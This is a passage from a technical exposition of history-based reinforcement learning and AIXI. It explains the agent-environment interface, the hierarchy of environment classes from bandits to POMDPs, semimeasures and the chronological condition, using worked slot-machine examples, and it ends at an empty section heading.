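# The input-output interface in history-based reinforcement learning and AIXI: what is assumed and which theorems depend on it

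## Actions, percepts, histories and policies

Reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. The learner, or agent, sends actions to the environment and receives observations and a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. History-based reinforcement learning lets these probabilities depend on all earlier actions, observations and rewards. Its best-known agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of general intelligence that no computer can run exactly.

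The theory separates the agent from its environment. The environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to what the agent perceives, given what it has done. The agent's rule for choosing actions affects those probabilities only through the actions it selects. This description fits a chess program well, but it is less accurate for a robot whose processor can overheat, because the robot's surroundings can then change how it chooses actions. Different theorems rely on different parts of the description, so each part needs an exact statement.

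### The interaction cycle

At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, … the agent sends an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The robot's world is continuous, but its electronics run at discrete frequencies, which makes discrete time steps less artificial. Rewards can be very scarce. In a chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

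The history before step t is the alternating record of actions and percepts $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy π takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment ν takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. The true environment, which the agent faces, is written μ. Unless stated otherwise, the sets of actions and percepts are finite and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

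*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a more mechanical version, in which the policy and environment are two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The policy writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the policy to read. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Only the reward distinguishes the roles of the two machines. Hutter includes it for the practical reason that people will eventually be the environment and want to decide what counts as good.

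### Two slot machines that differ in one arm

The following example has two actions, *a* and *b*, and no observations, so a percept is just a reward of 0 or 1. (The subscripted $a_t$ still means the action the agent sends at time t.) The agent does not know which of two environments it faces.

| | chance that *a* pays 1 | chance that *b* pays 1 | prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| environment 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | ½ |
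| environment 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | ½ |

In a multi-armed bandit, the probability of each percept depends only on the current action, regardless of the history. Bandits are among the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. The prior is the probability that the agent assigns to each environment before it receives any percepts.

Suppose the policy tosses a fair coin at each step to decide between *a* and *b*. The chance that the first two steps produce "*a*, reward 1, *b*, reward 0" in environment 1 is ½ × 0.8 × ½ × 0.4 = 0.08. In general, a policy and an environment together produce a history distribution,

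$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Leaving out the policy's factors gives the probability of the percepts when someone supplies the actions, written $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, where 1:t means "from step 1 to step t". For the same two steps, it equals 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in environment 1 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in environment 2. The double bar is a reminder that, as Leike stresses, an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, since it gives no probability to the actions on its own.

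Averaging the environments by their prior weights $w(\nu)$ gives the Bayesian mixture ξ:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Before the first step, the mixture assigns a reward probability of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55 to *a* and 0.6 to *b*. After some experience, the agent replaces the prior with the posterior, the probability of each environment given the history. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior weight by the probability that environment gave to the observed percepts, then divides by the mixture's probability for them. After the two steps above, environment 1 has posterior probability ½ × 0.32 / 0.22, or 8/11. The whole shift from ½ comes from the reward after *a*, because the outcome of *b* has the same probability in both environments and cancels.

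The probabilities of the policy's random action choices also cancel. Both environments are paired with the same policy, so its factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The agent can therefore learn about the environment without a theory of how it chose its own actions. This depends on the sharp separation between agent and environment.

A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward, with the expectation taken under the mixture ξ. If only one step remains, it chooses *b*, since 0.6 exceeds 0.55. With two steps left, *b* is still the better first action, with an expected total reward of 1.2 against 1.185 for *a*. With three steps left, *a* is the better first action, at 1.8355 against 1.8, because the agent can repeat *a* if it is rewarded and switch to *b* with little loss if it is not. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore does explore, but only when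 the expected gain from the information outweighs the expected reward it gives up to get it.

### Probability that goes missing

In the example, the probabilities of reward 0 and reward 1 add up to one. When an arbitrary computer program generates the environment, the sum can be less than one, because the program may print a few percepts and then halt or run forever without printing another. For instance, if a machine responds to each action by giving reward 1 with probability 0.5, giving reward 0 with probability 0.4, and freezing permanently with probability 0.1, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 0.9.

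A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for such gaps. It gives the empty sequence a probability of at most one, and it gives every sequence x at least as much probability as all the one-symbol extensions of x put together. If equality holds everywhere, it is an ordinary probability measure. Rescaling the probabilities, here to 5/9 and 4/9, removes the gap. However, the semimeasures in this theory are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates that rise toward their values, though there may be no way to tell how close an estimate is. Rescaling the universal mixture destroys this property.

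The missing probability also needs an interpretation, because a frozen machine gives no reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work that treats this probability as the agent's chance of death, which is equivalent to moving into a state that gives zero reward forever. On this reading, the zero point of the reward scale matters. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy in an ordinary environment, but where interaction can end, an agent whose rewards are all negative does better by ending it. The earlier work finds suicidal behaviour in such agents.

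### AIXI

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a very large class of environments and a particular prior. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced it in 2000, and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the theory at length. The class contains every environment that is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and whose percepts do not depend on later actions. The prior weight of an environment ν is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 10. Every environment in the class has a positive weight. The exact weights depend on which universal Turing machine (a machine that can run every program)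 is used, because a program that is short on one such machine may be long on another.

At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. With a last step m and a universal machine U, the definition fits on one line:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

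The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q, of length ℓ(q), that print exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when they receive the actions $a_{1:m}$. Since $e_{1:m}$ includes the percepts already received, the sum excludes any program that would have printed different ones, and AIXI learns only through this exclusion. The formula multiplies the total future reward by the sum of the remaining weights. Sums over percepts then alternate with maxima over actions, because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. The programs are deterministic, but the formula also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

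*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the name AIXI more loosely, for the optimal policy in the mixture over any countable class of environments with positive prior weights. In that sense, the three-step calculation for the slot machines describes a small AIXI. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. The current textbook is Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers the prerequisites and the twenty years of results since the 2005 book.

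### Four assumptions behind the set-up

Leike calls this setup the dualistic model, in which the agent is distinct from the environment and influences it only through actions, and the environment influences the agent only through percepts. He considers the model accurate for algorithms that play chess, Go or video games but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and run on its physics. The label "dualism" covers several assumptions that can fail separately, as small changes to the slot machines show.

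The chronological condition is that percepts do not depend on future actions. If two sequences of actions agree up to time t, the environment must assign the same probabilities to the percepts up to time t under both. A machine that paid today only if the player was going to choose *b* tomorrow would violate this condition.

A separate assumption is that the same environment function ν holds for every policy π. The inputs of ν are a history and an action, but not π. Suppose a machine can inspect the player's program, and action *a* pays with probability 0.8 if the program was certain to choose *a*, but with probability 0.3 if it chose *a* by tossing a coin. Two players can then take the same action after the same history and face different odds, so no single ν describes the machine for both of them. The chronological condition still holds, since the payment depends on nothing that happens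 later. Standard Bayesian agents have no hypothesis in which the environment depends on the policy in this way, because their prior ranges over environments alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts them with embedded Bayesian agents, whose prior covers agent and environment jointly and so allows the two to depend on each other.

The environment must also not overwrite the policy. Suppose a machine pays exactly as in environment 1, whoever plays, but the first choice of *b* causes a fault that replaces the player's program with one that always chooses *b*. The odds given the history and the action are still the same for every player, but after the fault π no longer produces the actions, so the product formula gives the wrong history distribution. If the fault only disconnected the buttons, the formula would still hold, since the policy would still choose the actions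 and ν could describe their lack of effect. The AIXI framework assumes that no overwriting occurs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI's policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". The paper mentions the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating him. A fixed policy can still prescribe different actions after different percepts, because it is a function of the history. The external policy assumption combines this requirement with the previous one: one environment function holds for all policies, and the policy chooses the actions taken.

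The remaining assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the agent's class contains the true environment μ and gives it positive prior weight. Suppose that *a* really gives a reward with probability 0.58, which matches neither environment 1 nor environment 2. Every reward from *a* multiplies the odds in favour of environment 1 by 8/3, and every failure multiplies them by 2/7. At a true rate of 0.58 these odds tend to rise over time, so an agent that keeps choosing *a* grows ever more certain of environment 1. It comes to expect an average reward of 0.8 from *a* and never goes back to *b*, which has a higher average reward than *a*. The other three assumptions hold in this example.

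Leike considers this last assumption weak for AIXI, whose class includes every computable environment, because the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and nothing suggests that the physical universe is not. However, Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI itself is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so AIXI-style agents cannot exactly represent a process that generates AIXI's actions along with its percepts.

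## MDPs, POMDPs and the general history-based environment

In both slot-machine environments of the previous section, the chance of a reward depended only on the latest action. AIXI's class also includes environments where that chance depends on the entire history, in any way that a program can compute. Most work in reinforcement learning uses one of two models between these extremes, the Markov decision process (MDP) and the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Both restrict how the past can affect the next percept, which determines how much an agent has to remember and whether it ever meets the same situation twice.

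### Four classes in one notation

An environment ν gives the probability of the next percept after any history and action. In a bandit the history drops out, and the agent observes nothing except the reward:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid a_t).$$

In an MDP the latest observation matters as well, but nothing before it does:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}a_t).$$

In an MDP, the latest observation contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so researchers call it the state. According to Leike, most Atari video games are MDPs if the four latest frames count as one observation. A single frame is not enough in a ball game because it does not show which way the ball is moving.

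A POMDP also has a state $s_t$ that makes the rest of the past irrelevant, but the agent does not observe it. The hidden state changes with probability $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}a_t)$ and then produces a percept with probability $q(e_t \mid s_t)$. To get the probability of the percepts, one adds up all the paths that the hidden states could have taken from a starting distribution $p_0$:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_0,\ldots,s_t} p_0(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t} p(s_k \mid s_{k-1}a_k)\,q(e_k \mid s_k).$$

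(Leike's thesis gives the product without the sum, which is the joint probability of the percepts and one particular path.) Hutter's general environment keeps only the chronological condition, so the next percept may depend on the history in any way.

Bandits, MDPs, POMDPs and general history-based environments are successively larger classes, each containing the one before it. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. An MDP is a POMDP whose state is the latest percept, which the agent observes without error. A POMDP is a general environment because summing over the hidden states leaves probabilities that depend only on actions and percepts.

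Some general environments are not POMDPs with finitely many states. One example is an environment that gives a reward of 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, whatever the agent does. Suppose a POMDP with n hidden states produced these rewards with certainty. Fix one action, and for each state pick one successor that has positive probability. The path through these successors returns to an earlier state within n steps and then repeats a loop forever, so its rewards eventually repeat with a fixed period. But the gaps between square numbers keep growing, so the rewards in the example never become periodic, and no such POMDP exists. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, construct other environments outside the finite POMDPs in which an agent can still learn to get the best long-run average reward.

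With infinitely many states, however, a POMDP can represent any environment. Leike's construction uses whole histories as states. Each transition appends the latest action and percept to the history, with the probability that ν assigns to that percept. Since the agent knows its own history, it knows the state. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) accordingly treats partially observable systems as MDPs over histories.

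This reduction is useful for planning but not for learning. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) defines value functions on histories instead of states, and they satisfy the usual recursive equations. But no history occurs twice in a single run, and with two actions and two possible rewards there are more than a million histories of length ten. Leike points out that algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state many times. One of the standard bounds he cites on the reward lost while learning is proportional to the number of states, so it guarantees nothing when there are infinitely many.

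### A machine with a hidden state

The following POMDP models a machine with two hidden states, hot and cold. The machine starts in either state with equal probability, and the player observes only the rewards. Action *a* flips the state with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Action *b* resets the state to hot or cold with equal probability. After each action, the machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if the new state is hot and 0.2 if it is cold, and otherwise gives 0.

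Suppose the player chooses *a* twice. The table gives the probability of each of two reward sequences along each path of hidden states after the first and second actions.

| hidden states | rewards 1, 1 | rewards 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| hot, hot | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072 |
| hot, cold | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 |
| cold, hot | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
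| cold, cold | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072 |
| total | 0.322 | 0.178 |

The totals are the percept probabilities ν(1, 1 ‖ *a*, *a*) and ν(0, 1 ‖ *a*, *a*). Dividing the combined probability of the paths that end in hot by the total gives the probability that the machine is hot now. This is 0.296/0.322, or about 0.92, after rewards 1, 1, and 0.104/0.178, or about 0.58, after rewards 0, 1. If the player chooses *a* again, the probability of a third reward of 1 is therefore 0.70 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

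Both histories end with the same action and percept, so a rule that uses only these cannot give both numbers. Using the last ten or hundred steps does not help, because as long as the player keeps choosing *a*, a long run of identical rewards brings the two predictions closer together but never makes them equal. The percept probabilities thus depend on the whole history, even though each hidden state depends only on the previous state and the action. Choosing *b* ends the dependence on earlier history, because the reset does not depend on the previous state.

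The Bayesian mixture of the two slot machines from the previous section is also a POMDP, whose hidden state is the identity of the true environment and never changes. Each environment on its own is a bandit, but the mixture is not, because the mixture's reward probability for *a* rises from 0.55 at the start to 0.66 after the history "*a*, reward 1, *b*, reward 0". However, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that a mixture of general history-based environments satisfies the chronological condition and so is itself a history-based environment. An agent can therefore plan with its mixture just as it would with a single known environment.

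### What a policy has to remember

In an MDP, two histories that end in the same state give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Any plan available after one is available after the other, with the same expected future reward. An action that is best after one is therefore best after both, provided the agent weighs future rewards in the same way each time. If there is a last step, the best action can also depend on the number of steps left. This is why, in the standard setting, every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

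A related result covers policies that are not optimal. Under geometric discounting, the most common form, every history-dependent policy in an MDP has the same occupancy measure as some randomized policy that depends only on the current state. The occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times that each action occurs in each state. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) explains the result for very general state spaces. In each state, the second policy chooses each action with the probability that the first policy chose it there, averaged over the first policy's discounted visits. The expected discounted reward depends only on the occupancy measure, so the two policies have the same value.

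Policies with the same occupancy measure can still have different history distributions. In an MDP with one state and two actions, a policy that tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever has the same occupancy measure as one that tosses a coin at every step. Without discounting, a history-dependent policy can have an occupancy measure that no policy based only on the state can match. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) considers a policy in such a one-state MDP that randomizes at the first step and always chooses the first action afterwards. Its expected count for the second action is one half. A policy that looks only at the state has the same probabilities at every step, so its expected count for the second action is either zero or infinite.

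In a POMDP, a policy that depends only on the latest observation can do badly. Suppose a machine always shows the same blank screen and gives a reward of 1 whenever the player's action differs from the previous one. A player with memory can alternate between *a* and *b* and get a reward of 1 at every step after the first. A player who looks only at the screen has to use the same action probabilities at every step. Always choosing the same action gets no reward, and tossing a fair coin gets ½ per step on average.

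Randomizing helps in this example only because the player has no memory. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, note that an agent with perfect recall loses nothing by using only deterministic policies. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) constructs POMDPs with one observation and K actions in which the best memoryless policy must give all K actions positive probability. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) cites a maze problem by Littman to show that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best history-dependent one. In its experiments, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one on 60% of the test problems, which suggests that the gap is often modest in practice.

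An agent does not always need the full history. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which a summary of it is enough for acting optimally. The summary must predict both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief state (the probability of each hidden state given the history) meets both conditions, but a fixed window of recent observations generally does not.

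For the hot-and-cold machine, the belief state is a single number, the probability that the machine is hot. With one step left, *a* is better than *b* exactly when this probability exceeds ½. If the player has chosen *a* throughout, the belief is 0.42 after rewards 1, 0, so the player should reset the machine. After rewards 1, 1, 0 the belief is 0.56, and the player should stay with *a*, although the latest reward is 0 in both cases. Computing the belief requires the probabilities p and q, which a learning agent does not know. In history-based theory, the agent conditions on the history itself and so does not need p and q, but the history grows with every step.

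### The shared interface and other learners

All four classes use the interface of the previous section, with its discrete turns and finite sets of actions and percepts. Only a finite amount of information therefore passes between agent and environment at each step. The same actions are available after every history, so if some moves are illegal, as in chess, the environment has to specify what happens when the agent tries one. The classes differ in what counts as the state and in whether the agent sees it.

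| class | what the next percept depends on | state | does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bandit | the action | a single, constant state | there is nothing to see |
| MDP | the latest observation and the action | the latest observation | yes |
| POMDP | the hidden state and the action | a hidden variable, usually with finitely many values | only indirectly, through percepts |
| general environment | the whole history and the action | none required, though the history can serve as one | yes, if the history is the state |

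Leike remarks that the MDP framework requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment. A learning agent's next action depends on what it has learned, and therefore on more than its latest action and percept. Such an agent is not Markov, so an MDP cannot contain another learner as a fixed part of the environment.

Suppose an opponent in a guessing game counts the player's past choices between two options, guesses the more frequent one, and gives the player a reward of 1 if the guess is wrong. If the player observes only the latest guess, the next reward can depend on every earlier choice. Adding the counts to the observation would restore the Markov property, but it would reveal the opponent's memory to the player and require infinitely many states. A POMDP with finitely many hidden states cannot represent this opponent, because the difference between the two counts can grow without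 bound.

A general environment can represent the opponent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how fixing the policies of some agents in a multi-agent environment leaves an environment for the remaining ones. The opponent's guesses change as it learns, but the function from its history to its next guess stays the same, and this function becomes part of ν. The player's prior may still give this ν no weight, in which case the prior lacks a grain of truth.

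### Recent challenges to the standard set-up

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that the field has standard models of environments, such as the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. They also argue that because every MDP has a fixed optimal policy, researchers tend to treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds one. They would rather treat learning as adaptation that need not end.

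Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, want to replace the MDP with what they call a history process. They object mainly to assumptions that usually accompany MDPs, such as the agent being able to return to earlier states, so switching to POMDPs would not resolve their objection. The history process is formally almost identical to Hutter's general environment. It maps a history and an action to probabilities over observations, and the reward is a separate function of the action and the observation. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, uses the same formalism.

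The larger change is in how Bowling and Elelimy evaluate an agent. After any history $h$, the rest of an environment $e$ is itself an environment, $e_h(h', a) = e(hh', a)$. At each history the agent reaches, they compare its expected reward with what it would get by modifying its policy in some systematic way from then on, and average the differences. An agent does well if no modification in a given set would have helped on average. They concede that this measure does not rank agents, since different agents reach different histories.

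Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) consider where the boundary between agent and environment lies in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define the interface as only a pair of finite sets, actions and observations, and point out that swapping the sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. This agrees with Hutter's two-machine version, where only the reward distinguishes the two roles.

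Jiang shows that the position of the boundary between agent and environment can change a theorem's conclusion. In his example, two situations occur equally often, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell them apart, perhaps because a preprocessing step makes them look the same. If this step belongs to the agent, the environment has two states, with optimal values 1 and 0. If it belongs to the environment, there is one state with value 0.5. The learner's behavior and its average reward of 0.5 are the same in both descriptions. But for a learner whose only hypothesis is that the value is 0.5, a standard guarantee gives a lower bound on average reward of 0.5 when the step belongs to the environment and only −0.5 when it belongs to the agent. Jiang develops an alternative analysis whose assumptions and guarantees do not depend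 on the boundary.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on where an observer draws the boundary and on what the observer counts as a cause, a goal and an adaptation. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of these choices to later work. The definitions of the four classes are unaffected by this argument because they apply once someone has fixed the sets of actions and percepts. However, Jiang's example shows that optimal values depend on the choice of boundary as well as the physical system.

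*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the interface from a model in which the agent is part of the environment. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid where the next colour of each cell depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite region of such an environment, with input cells, output cells and internal cells. The paper proves that if, over some number of steps, the surroundings can affect the internal cells only through the input cells, then the region acts as a policy with memory in a POMDP with countably many states. The theorem does not apply if something outside can reach the internal cells by another route, as when a slot machine overwrites the player's program.

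## Why percepts may not depend on future actions

The four classes of environment in the previous section satisfy the chronological condition, which requires that percepts do not depend on future actions. If an environment violates this condition, some policies cannot interact with it in any consistent way. The condition has three common forms, which are equivalent for ordinary probability measures.

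### Three forms of one condition

Suppose that an environment ν takes a whole infinite sequence of actions and returns a probability measure over infinite sequences of percepts. Nothing so far prevents the first percept from depending on the hundredth action. Leike rules this out by comparing action sequences that agree up to time t:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:\infty})=\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:\infty})\quad\text{whenever } a_{1:t}=a'_{1:t}.$$

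This prefix form justifies the shorter notation $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, which leaves out the later actions.

Veness and colleagues start instead from a separate probability function for each number of steps, and link these functions by a sum over the last percept:

$$\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $a_t$, so the sum on the left cannot depend on it. For example, if the player of the previous section's hot-and-cold machine chooses *a* twice, the reward pairs 1, 1 and 1, 0 have probabilities 0.322 and 0.178. If the player chooses *a* and then *b*, which resets the machine, each pair has probability 0.25. In both cases the two probabilities add up to 0.5, the probability that the first reward is 1.

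The product form builds the whole measure out of one-step conditionals, each of which sums to one over $e_k$:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

We can prove that the three forms are equivalent by showing that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first.

The prefix form implies the sum form. For any infinite action sequence, ν returns a probability measure, so the probabilities of all the one-percept extensions of $e_{<t}$ add up to the probability of $e_{<t}$. By the prefix form, the probability of $e_{<t}$ depends only on $a_{<t}$.

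Now assume the sum form, and define the one-step conditional as the ratio

$$\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

By the sum form, these ratios sum to 1 over all values of $e_t$. When the ratios from step 1 to step t are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the probability of the whole percept sequence. If a denominator is zero, any conditional distribution works, because an earlier factor is already zero. This gives the product form.

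Finally, suppose the product form holds. The product for the first $t$ percepts contains only the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$, so changing later actions cannot change it. Since every factor sums to one, the products for different lengths are consistent and define a single measure over infinite percept sequences, so the prefix form holds.

### The version for semimeasures

A semimeasure leaves some probability that the percepts stop. The sum form then becomes an inequality, which must hold for every action $a_t$:

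$$\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\le\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}).$$

The difference between the two sides is the probability that the environment produces $e_{<t}$ and then, after $a_t$, produces nothing more.

The difference may depend on $a_t$. Suppose a machine freezes with probability 0.1 when the player presses *a*, but never when the player presses *b*. At the first step, the percept probabilities then sum to 0.9 after *a* and to 1 after *b*. Hutter defines chronological probability distributions by the property that the sum over the last percept is independent of the last action. A chronological semimeasure need not have this property. The action can affect whether another percept arrives, but not the percepts that came before it.

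For a semimeasure, the only change to the product form is that each factor sums to at most one. The prefix form stays the same, but if ν takes infinite action sequences, we have to assume that form separately. For example, a machine could produce a first percept with probability 0.9 if the second action will be *a*, and with probability 1 if it will be *b*. Each action sequence then gives a valid semimeasure, but the probability of the first percept depends on a future action. If we assume the prefix form, the proof above works with inequalities instead of equalities.

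### An environment with an impossible loop

Let actions and percepts be 0 or 1, and suppose that the first percept always equals the second action, $e_1=a_2$. The first action and the second percept don't matter here. If the actions are fixed in advance, this environment gives a valid probability distribution, in which the first percept equals $a_2$ with probability one. A problem arises when the second action depends on the first percept.

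Suppose actions and percepts are binary and the environment sets the first percept equal to the second action, so that $e_1=a_2$. If the policy copies the first percept, two histories are consistent. Both symbols can be 0 or both can be 1, and neither the policy nor the environment determines which occurs. If the policy instead chooses the opposite of the first percept, no history is consistent, because the environment requires $e_1$ and $a_2$ to be equal and the policy requires them to differ.

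Multiplying the policy and environment probabilities, which normally gives the history distribution, fails here too. Let p be the probability that the policy chooses 0 after percept 0, and q the probability that it chooses 1 after percept 1. Over all histories, the products add up to p + q. The sum is 2 for the copying policy and 0 for the opposite one. It equals 1, as a probability distribution requires, only if p = 1 − q. The formula therefore works only for policies that choose the second action with the same probabilities after either percept.

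An environment's history probabilities sum to 1 with every policy exactly when the environment is chronological. Suppose it is not chronological and that, after the same first action, a first percept e is more likely when the second action is *b* than when it is *c*. One policy always chooses *c* second, and another chooses *b* after e and *c* after any other percept. Their totals differ by the difference between the two probabilities of e, so they cannot both be 1. For longer histories, the same argument is applied to the last action and then backwards. If the environment is chronological, summing over the last percept, then the last action, and so on back to the start always gives 1.

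The same difficulty arises in control theory. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, describes a general system by coupled equations in which each variable may depend on all the others and on random disturbances, a description Hans Witsenhausen used in the early 1970s to study distributed control. Raginsky has to assume that the equations have exactly one solution for each value of the disturbances. For binary variables, the equations $e_1=a_2$ and $a_2=e_1$ have two solutions, while $e_1=a_2$ and $a_2=1-e_1$ have none. To study causality, Raginsky restricts attention to sequential systems, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones and on its own disturbance, so the equations can be solved one at a time. An agent and a chronological environment form such a system, in the order $a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2, \ldots$

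The condition allows a percept to match a later action. If the first percept is a fair coin toss and the policy copies it as the next action, then $e_1=a_2$ in every history, but the environment is still chronological. An environment may also predict the next action from the earlier ones. If the prediction uses the policy itself, the environment is policy-dependent, which raises a separate problem.

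### Supplying actions and observing them

The notation ν(e‖a) resembles that of a conditional probability. An ordinary conditional probability of e given a is the joint probability of both divided by the probability of a, but an environment assigns no probability to actions, so this ratio is undefined until we add a policy. Even then, the ratio usually differs from ν(e‖a).

Suppose a player first chooses *a* on the hot-and-cold machine, then chooses *a* again if the reward is 1 and *b* if it is 0. The table compares the reward probabilities when someone supplies the actions *a*, *a* with the probabilities an onlooker would assign after learning that this player chose *a* both times.

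| rewards | someone supplies *a*, *a* | the onlooker learns that the player chose *a*, *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.322 | 0.644 |
| 1, 0 | 0.178 | 0.356 |
| 0, 1 | 0.178 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.322 | 0 |

The onlooker learns the first reward from the player's second choice, but learns nothing about it when someone supplies *a* as the second action without having looked at that reward.

The one-step factors are ordinary conditional probabilities. After the history "*a*, reward 1" and the action *a*, the next reward is 1 with probability 0.644 in both columns, since 0.322/0.5 = 0.644/1. The policy chose the action using only the history, so once the history is known, the action gives no further information about the next percept. The two columns differ because conditioning the whole percept sequence on the whole action sequence makes later actions evidence about earlier percepts.

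Hutter's 2005 book calls environments "chronological conditional semimeasures". Leike considers this term confusing and replaces "conditional" with "contextual", since the actions are a context in which ν assigns probabilities to percepts. The notation varies too. Hutter's 2003 overview underlines the symbols that have probabilities but not the actions, while Veness and colleagues use the ordinary conditional probability bar.

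Adding up its values also shows that ν is not a joint distribution. With two available actions, the values of ν(e‖a) over all histories of length t add up to $2^t$, because the percept probabilities add up to one for each of the $2^t$ action sequences. Wyeth and Hutter turn such an environment into a semimeasure over joint histories by adding a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, which brings the total back to one or less. Any other policy would also work.

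### Causal conditioning and intervention

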